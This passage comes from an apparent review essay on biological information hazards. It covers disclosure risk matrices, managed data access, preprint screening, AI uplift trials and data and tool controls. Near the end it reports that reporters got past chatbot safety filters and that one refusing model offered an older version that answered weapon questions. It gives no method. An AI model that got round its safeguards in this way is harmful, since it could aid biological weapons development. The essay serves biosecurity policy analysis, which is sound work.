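Some answers on the longer form receive scores from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact. The team averages each set, converts the averages into what Atanda and colleagues call "anchored" scores, and finds the matching cell in a five-by-five matrix. The cell gives a risk group, which leads to a recommendation:

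| Risk group | Disclosure risk | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Low | None | Proceed without restriction |
| Intermediate | Some | Do the research, but publish without hazardous details such as methods or sensitive data |
| High | Major | Do the research, but share results only with selected people who need them |
| Critical | Major | Do not do the research |

Atanda and colleagues list four categories in their summary but three in a later chapter. Their scoring uses four risk groups, but two of them, "high" and "critical", share the label "major". It is better to go by the risk group than the label, because a project with major disclosure risks might either continue privately or stop altogether.

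In an invented example, a team surveys forty veterinary clinics to learn how quickly they report unusual animal deaths. Before starting, the researchers answer "maybe" to the opening question, because a list of slow clinics might show someone where an outbreak would go unnoticed. Six weeks in, they give likelihood scores of 3, 3, 4 and 2, which average 3, and impact scores of 2, 2, 1 and 3, which average 2. If the anchored scores are also 3 and 2, the project falls in the intermediate group. The team can publish the typical delay and ways to shorten it while leaving out the clinics' names. It can also tell each clinic its own result privately, in line with the principle of disadvantaging bad actors. If the slow clinics have improved by the end of the project, the team can use the final assessment to argue for releasing more.

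The scores look more precise than the judgements behind them. The impact score draws on questions about, for example, detecting misuse and tracing who was responsible. Atanda and colleagues concede that a research team may lack the expertise to answer these. They accept "I don't know" as an answer and expect the organisation's leaders to examine these questions more closely. They also acknowledge that the matrix can put a 0.01% chance and a 1% chance in the same likelihood band, although the expected harm differs a hundredfold. For unlikely but grave outcomes, which most worry people in biosecurity, they recommend careful judgement and perhaps a direct calculation.

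The independent review is also limited, because leaders convene a panel of internal and external experts only when they think a case needs one, and the panel only advises. Much therefore depends on the lead researcher noticing a hazard and her managers taking it seriously. Atanda and colleagues tried the questions in a tabletop exercise and on RAND projects, but they do not report testing whether two teams would give the same project the same score.

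### When reviewers disagree

Microsoft and Twist Bioscience, a company that makes DNA to order, tested the software that such companies use to screen orders for dangerous sequences. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025), James Diggans of Twist said that reviewers of an early report on the study had widely differing opinions, which reflected their own tolerance for risk. The most cautious reviewers had outsized influence, because the team kept removing information until everyone was satisfied.

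Such a process gives every reviewer a veto, which is the unilateralist's curse in reverse. Diggans wanted a shared vocabulary for information hazards and more formal norms about which ones count as significant. He also pointed out that reviewers cannot settle disagreements about a hazard by making a suspect protein and testing whether it would work as a weapon.

Nick Sofroniew of EvolutionaryScale, a company that develops AI models of proteins, told the same workshop that its outside reviewers had reached agreement fairly easily. He thought this might be because the company had asked them to focus on concrete, immediate risks rather than hypothetical ones. But that focus could also exclude rare disasters and dangers that depend on future technology.

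The screening study led to a paper in *Science* in October 2025. According to The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025), the journal rejected the first submission because it was too vague for others to reproduce the work. The team therefore needed a way to share the details with only some readers.

Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes how the researchers worked confidentially with the companies and waited to publish until improved screening was widely in use. They also consulted government agencies, biosecurity organisations and policy experts, some of whom urged full transparency and others restraint. They then placed the sensitive data and code with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit. Scientists who want access must state their identity, affiliation and purpose, and a committee of experts reviews each request. The material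 is divided into tiers by potential hazard, and approved users sign agreements that include non-disclosure terms.

Under this managed-access arrangement, IBBIS can lift restrictions once the risks subside, and another trusted organisation can take over if IBBIS closes. An endowment from the study's team pays for the programme. To Microsoft's knowledge, no leading journal had formally endorsed tiered access for an information hazard before.

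Managed access fits the lesson of the botulinum case because an independent committee, rather than the discoverer, decides which scientists can check the work. Its value will depend on whether a sceptical rival can get the data quickly. Waiting for a fix may be harder to do in other cases. The screening team had a limited number of companies to warn, and those companies could update their software, but someone who discovers a weakness in a vaccine may have no comparable fix to wait for.

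### Screening preprints

Biologists can also avoid journal review, at least at first, by posting a preprint. In *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much potentially sensitive material appears this way. They collected 52,713 preprints posted on bioRxiv in 2024 and 2025. A keyword search of titles and abstracts, using terms such as the names of pathogens on official control lists, narrowed these to 2,361. They then had a language model, GPT-4.1, score the 1,000 most recent on 17 criteria.

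The model scored each title and abstract from 0 to 5 on every criterion, in three separate runs. Sharma and colleagues flagged the 232 papers that averaged 3 or more on at least one criterion. These made up 23% of a group they had already selected for relevance. If the same rate held for all 2,361 papers, about 550 would be flagged, or roughly 1% of the original collection. Human reviewers would have to check about five a week, which seems manageable for a preprint server.

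It is less clear that they would be looking at the right five. Sharma and colleagues did no large-scale check against human judgement, and a title and abstract leave out most of the methods. Two control groups of 500 papers each, one from outside biology, scored close to zero, so the scoring does separate relevant papers from irrelevant ones. But a second model gave the keyword-selected papers an average score of 0.19, compared with 1.16 from GPT-4.1, so a different model might have flagged a very different number of papers.

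GPT-4.1's results also varied between runs. Sharma and colleagues measured agreement between runs with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Only eight of the 17 criteria reached 0.67, the usual minimum for exploratory work, and none reached the 0.80 needed for reliable conclusions. Even perfect agreement would not show that the flags were correct. The paper also uses different names for several criteria in different places, which makes it hard to tell what the model scored consistently.

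Sharma and colleagues avoid calling the flagged papers dangerous or their authors negligent. They suggest that preprint servers let authors declare sensitive content with a checkbox, and that journals keep abstracts open while limiting detailed methods to verified researchers. They also suggest that biosafety committees use automated scores to decide which submissions experts should read first. This last use suits the evidence best, because a false alarm takes some of an expert's time but does not block a paper. Whoever runs such a system should keep the results private, since a ranked list of worrying papers would be an attention hazard.

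### What forums can do

Online forums have no biosafety committees, and their users can publish in seconds. Gregory Lewis has advised users to try to avoid coming up with ideas that are both novel and potentially dangerous, and not to publish any they do come up with. He judges novelty by what a relatively uninformed bad actor would know, so drawing attention to obscure scientific work can count as sharing a novel idea. The advice covers general ideas as well as technical details, because noticing that a technology could be misused is sometimes harder than working out how.

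This standard is stricter than the 2019 post's view of information that is already available. Lewis's test applies only to potentially dangerous ideas. Without that condition it would forbid most of a biology textbook, so its effect depends heavily on how people judge danger. He recommends having a clear purpose for any disclosure and distrusting vague purposes, such as improving background knowledge. He would also first tell the few people who can act on a concern, because they can still tell the public later, but nobody can take back a public post.

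Moderators need a rule for posts that are already published. In March 2020, somebody asked LessWrong to delete a post criticising the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's response to the coronavirus. Ben Pace, a site administrator, refused and explained why in *Thoughts on the Scope of LessWrong’s Infohazard Policies* (2020). Pace believed that people working on catastrophic biological risks agreed on suppressing only two kinds of information: designs, even rough ones, for pathogens that could kill millions of people, and weaknesses in systems that adversaries were currently attacking.

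Pace would move a post containing such a design back to the author's drafts, talk to the author and offer to introduce them to people who had thought about the problem. If the author didn't seem to care about the harm, Pace would remove the post. The author could still publish it elsewhere, but LessWrong ranks highly in search results, so removal would make the design harder to find.

Pace defended criticism of the CDC, arguing that readers needed to know when they could rely on official advice, that institutions are most likely to improve during a crisis, and that open discussion of powerful bodies is worth protecting even when it carries risks. Pace could imagine removing advice on escaping quarantine, but later doubted even that example, because people who break quarantine are often protesting against a government they distrust.

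One commenter replied that the real objection to the post was its quality, saying that it contained factual errors and encouraged people who knew nothing about COVID-19 to ignore the CDC. Pace had blurred the issue by counting arguments with false conclusions as information hazards, which Bostrom's definition excludes. A moderator can deal with a misleading post by correcting it, but correcting a true and dangerous one may only make it more useful. Another commenter pointed out that the 2019 taxonomy offered little guidance on public advice during an outbreak, when officials may mislead people about masks, for example, to save supplies for hospitals.

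Lewis's simplest suggestion, in a comment on Crawford and colleagues' post, was to run things by someone else before sharing them, and he offered to be that person. This works only if authors think to ask. Pace mentioned that LessWrong's engineers had considered features for publishing in stages, which could add a private review to the site for topics such as bioweapons.

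## How AI changes the hazards of biological information

Most advice on disclosure assumes that few people will find a fact in an obscure journal, that someone who lacks a crucial piece of information usually won't find it, and that someone who has all the information must still learn the laboratory work. AI may weaken each of these obstacles, though different kinds of AI affect different ones.

General chat models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini learn largely from text. They can gather scattered knowledge, explain it at the user's level and answer follow-up questions, so obscurity protects dangerous information less than it did. When developers connect these models to other software, they become agents that can carry out a series of steps. Biological models learn from DNA or protein sequences, and they predict how molecules behave or design new ones. They could supply information missing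 from the literature, because a useful design may be one that nobody has published. In Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), Jassi Pannu of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security says her proposals are motivated by concern about biological models, not off-the-shelf chatbots.

LLMs and biological models are starting to work together. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested seven agents at RAND and found that they could take the first steps in using such models. Someone without the expertise to run a biological model might therefore get an agent to do it. Lee, Worland and colleagues did not establish that the agents could design anything dangerous, and they recommend testing that next.

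The category of "information infrastructure misuse hazard" in Bostrom's catalogue fits chat models well. It is the risk that an information system will serve a harmful end while working as designed. A chat model that correctly answers an attacker's question about virology has not malfunctioned, since a vaccine researcher would want the same answer. Making the model more accurate can therefore make this hazard worse. Developers can add filters, but there is often little besides the conversation to show who is asking and why.

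### Does it matter if a model repeats public information?

Sceptics say chat models only present what is already on the internet. The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026) drew on transcripts from scientists who had tested the models. Google and OpenAI defended some of the answers by saying the information was public. Alexandra Sanderford of Anthropic said there was "an enormous difference" between plausible-sounding text and what a person would need to act.

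But finding, checking and combining public information takes work, and a model can do some of it. It can create an attention hazard by picking out the important facts. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist whom an AI company had hired to test its product, told the newspaper that the chatbot answered questions he hadn't thought to ask. Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert who read the transcripts, thought some could help skilled biologists refine a plan. Readers cannot judge for themselves because the newspaper withheld the specifics, for the same reason Endy declined to list what was new in the horsepox paper.

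Researchers can test the sceptics' claim that AI models merely repeat what a search would find by comparing a group that has only the internet with a group that also has AI models. Any advantage for the second group is called uplift, and it should be close to zero if the sceptics are right.

### Trials with novices

RAND ran an early trial of this kind in 2024. According to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), the trial compared 15 teams and found no significant uplift (p = 0.64). Models were much weaker then, so the result is now mainly of historical interest.

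More recent trials have found large effects on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems from eight sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants without a scientific background alternated between working with and without AI. The other 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, each worked either with AI or without it. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat human experts on three of the four problem sets that experts had attempted.

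A ratio can look impressive when the starting point is low, and *Novice Uplift?*, a critical blog post, puts the underlying accuracies at about 5% without AI and 17% with it. Those rounded figures give a ratio nearer 3.4, so the headline number may not be based on them exactly, but they suggest that novices with AI still got most answers wrong. The comparison with experts also needs care, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. Participants knew which condition they were in, which could have affected their effort. Even so, the lower end of the confidence interval is well above 1, which is hard to reconcile with the view that models add nothing to a web search.

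The models working alone often scored higher than the novices using them. This suggests that the novices were poor at getting help from the models or at recognising good advice. Better training or more capable agents might therefore increase uplift even if the models' knowledge of biology stayed the same.

A laboratory trial gave a different result. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-week trial, held in the summer of 2025, of 153 people with little laboratory experience. Participants worked in a laboratory on five tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without their usual safety classifiers, so the trial did not simply measure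 how often they refused to answer.

The main test was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four people in the AI group did (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant in the full sample. The difference in growing cells came closest to significance, with 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the internet group succeeding (p = 0.059).

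With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. The internet group had five successes, so the AI group would have needed about 13 to reach the usual 5% significance threshold, and even a doubling of the success rate would have gone undetected. In an analysis added afterwards, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). The data are compatible with no benefit or a substantial one, but they count against the very large effects that the computer-based study found.

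Hong and colleagues attribute part of the gap to tacit knowledge. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching than by reading. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models and found another cause. In one of the core tasks, participants first had to choose materials and a method, which they could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials, although many had also requested wrong ones. Only 29 went on to use the right materials with the right method, and 12 of those completed the task.

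The success rate at the bench was therefore 12 out of 29, or 41%, rather than 12 out of 56, or 21%. The higher figure may overstate the skill of novices in general, since those who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench. Still, it shows that bad advice caused some of the failures that observers had attributed to a lack of manual skill. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, models released in 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes. To the extent that such mistakes held novices back in 2025, the null result is a poor guide to what newer models can do.

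The skills that make up tacit knowledge also vary widely in difficulty. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, place them on a spectrum, from basic manual techniques that a novice can learn in days or weeks to the judgement needed to diagnose an unfamiliar failure, which takes years. The trial by Hong and colleagues supports this account. More than half of the internet group learned to grow cells without any AI, which surprised the researchers, but very few people in either group completed the whole sequence. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, warn that safety assessments that count on tacit knowledge as a barrier may create a false sense of security.

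Automation could let some users run experiments without any hands-on lab work. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, discusses a laboratory in Shanghai where agents turn plain-language requests into experiments on DNA. People still had to build the laboratory, prepare its chemicals and fix some equipment failures. Turner points out that the work does not show that a novice could do anything dangerous there.

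The choice of comparison group matters more as models improve. In November 2026, Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* described a small trial in which novices planned a hazardous virology project on paper, using either an early version of Beam or a rival model, Kimi K3. The result was not statistically significant, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. Such a trial measures how much a new model adds to those already available. If every developer compared its model only with the latest rival, each release might look harmless while the total uplift over using the internet alone kept growing.

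The three newer trials recruited only novices, so they do not measure how much AI helps people who already have some training. Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai, told the New York Times that he doubted a do-it-yourself attacker could manage something as complex as a virus, but that he was concerned about experienced people using AI. The horsepox dispute centered on this capable middle group, whose members can already do much of the bench work and are better able than novices to notice when a model is wrong.

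### The case for controlling data

Because biological models may produce new knowledge, some researchers want to control the data that goes into them. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) proposes restricting access to a narrow set of pathogen data and leaving almost everything else open. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) sets out how this might work. Pannu is an author of both papers. More than 100 researchers endorsed an earlier, more general call to keep AI from being used for bioweapons, which included data controls, but Axios mistakenly reported that they had endorsed the framework itself.

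Bloomfield and colleagues start from the claim that a model's capabilities depend on its training data. They cite two models whose developers deliberately left out viral data. ESM3, a protein model, did noticeably worse on virus-related tests when trained without viral proteins. Evo 2, a genome model, did poorly on tasks involving human viruses after its developers excluded the viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. People who have both the model and the missing data can later undo such an exclusion.

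These results show that data matter, but because both developers removed viral data wholesale, they don't show that withholding a small, carefully chosen part would have a similar effect. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that models need more specialised data to acquire the most dangerous capabilities, because sequences alone reveal too little about how a virus behaves. They acknowledge that several models already make useful predictions from sequences alone, and that the framework will need revision if models turn out to generalise well in this way.

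The next premise is that most of the worrying data do not exist yet. *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), a commentary on a National Academies report, notes that databases hold millions of viral sequences but link few of them to detailed measurements of what the viruses do. Producing those measurements takes money and expertise, while computing power and code are easy to get. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore regard data as an unusually good point of control.

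As Bostrom pointed out, nobody can restrict data that has already been widely copied, so the proposal applies only to new data. That makes it more realistic but limits what the lower tiers can achieve, since new data may add little to a model's abilities if similar data is already abundant online. The restrictions would do the most good for kinds of data that are still scarce in public sources.

Bloomfield and colleagues also argue that the limits can be narrow. They sort pathogen data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) by how much the data could add to the dangerous capabilities of a model trained on them. BDL-0 covers the vast majority of biological data and carries no restrictions. The higher levels range from data from which a model can learn general patterns to data that could help it predict or design pathogens more dangerous to people than those found in nature. The checks also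 become stricter, from managed access at BDL-1 to verified identity, approval of the particular use and, at BDL-4, screening in advance. The levels do not correspond to laboratory biosafety levels, despite the similar name.

The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) gives reasons to doubt that such narrow data restrictions are possible. It is hard to tell which features of the training data lead to a neural network's predictions, so developers cannot identify in advance the few data points whose removal would block harmful predictions but preserve useful ones. The main alternative would be to exclude large amounts of data, which the report considers impractical and likely to hinder research. It recommends instead that agencies invest in high-quality public data and record where the data come from. The commentary on the report also recommends monitoring for large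 new datasets, because they can be an early sign that a new capability is coming.

This objection applies more directly to leaving data out of training than to checking who receives them, which is what the BDL proposal does. But a board that assigns levels must still predict which data will matter, and Bloomfield and colleagues call their own assignments preliminary. Monitoring can also fail, because a worrying dataset may already be public by the time someone notices it, when it is too late to restrict. Bloomfield and colleagues ask for tests of models with and without particular kinds of data, which would help settle the disagreement.

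Their last premise is that legitimate researchers can keep their access. For the most sensitive data, they suggest trusted research environments, in which scientists send their code to a secure system and take away only results that have passed a check. Health researchers in England already study patient records this way. Training a large AI model in such an environment would be harder, because it needs far more computing power and the finished model is a result that researchers may want to take away. All of Us, a US health research programme, does not let researchers remove the models they train on its data.

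Delay is another worry. Committees at the National Institutes of Health can take months to consider a request for human genetic data, and scientists have little chance of appeal. Bloomfield and colleagues propose a guaranteed deadline for decisions and a right of appeal to a neutral body. They would also put an independent Pathogen Data Board in charge of the rules, rather than the agency that funds the research, and apply the rules to private companies.

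Even a short delay could be harmful in an outbreak. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions on data about a pathogen that is causing one. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post by an admirer of the proposal, asks whether that could happen fast enough. Scientists shared the first genome of the new coronavirus on January 10, 2020, and vaccine makers chose their candidates before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. A panel would have had to grant the exception before anyone knew how serious the disease was. An automatic exception, triggered for example when a health agency reports that a new human pathogen is spreading, would avoid the wait for a panel, but it would also open the data when some of it might be most hazardous.

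### Managed access to tools

Developers can also control who uses a finished model. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), written for the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, proposes sorting tools into four risk levels. It distinguishes between giving someone the full model and letting them use it through an interface that the developer runs.

| Risk level of the tool | Who may have the full model | Who may use it through the developer's interface |
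|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Legitimate users with a reason to need it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4, high | Legitimate users with a specific project that requires it | Legitimate users with a reason to need it |

The checks are looser for people who use the model through an interface than for people who receive the full model, because the developer can watch for unusual requests and keep safeguards in place. People who hold the full model can remove the safeguards and pass it on, and the developer cannot get it back. An interface can also widen access, since many biologists lack the computers or technical skill to run a model themselves.

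Carter and Butchello worry that checks on legitimacy will favour people at rich, established institutions over newer groups, particularly in the Global South. They recommend flexible criteria, and one expert they interviewed wanted a person rather than software to make the decisions. Human review costs money, and small academic teams may not be able to fund it for long. NTI therefore asks funders to pay for shared platforms and to offer cheap hosting to developers who manage access properly.

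Tool controls and data controls cover some of each other's gaps. A skilled team with enough computing power can rebuild a restricted model if its training data and code are public. If the data are restricted but anyone can download the finished model for free, much of what the model learned from them is still available to everyone.

### What developers and governments have done

Several developers have adopted restrictions voluntarily. Google DeepMind lets anyone use a version of AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein structures, through an interface, but gives the full model only to noncommercial users. EvolutionaryScale offers ESM3 through an interface and has openly released a smaller version for academic research. Both commercial motives and security influence such decisions. OpenAI filtered hazardous biological knowledge from the training data of a model it released for anyone to download,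 according to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025).

*Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026), a summary of that year's *International AI Safety Report*, describes a wide gap in safeguards between chat models and biological ones. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all added safeguards to new chat models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Only 3% of the 375 biological AI tools in a survey had any safeguards. Pannu told Axios in February 2026 that developers who left out viral data were relying on their best guess, because there was no expert-backed guidance on which data posed a meaningful risk.

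The safeguards on chat models are also uneven. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting the information they wanted, although the models dated from 2025. Google told the New York Times that its newest models no longer answered the more serious of the scientists' questions. But the newspaper got past ChatGPT's filters with a standard technique. When Claude refused one of the newspaper's questions, the program offered to continue with an older version, which answered in detail.

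Governments already restrict some biological data, but often for reasons other than biosecurity. The National Institutes of Health, for example, controls access to human genetic data mainly to protect privacy. *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy* (Judd, May 2026) proposed a managed-access framework for American biological data, partly because much of it is in separate collections that researchers cannot easily combine. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, September 2026) discussed five cases in which scientists had used Claude for worrying biological research. Anthropic had blocked the work voluntarily, and Gounder wrote that no legal rules would have required it to.
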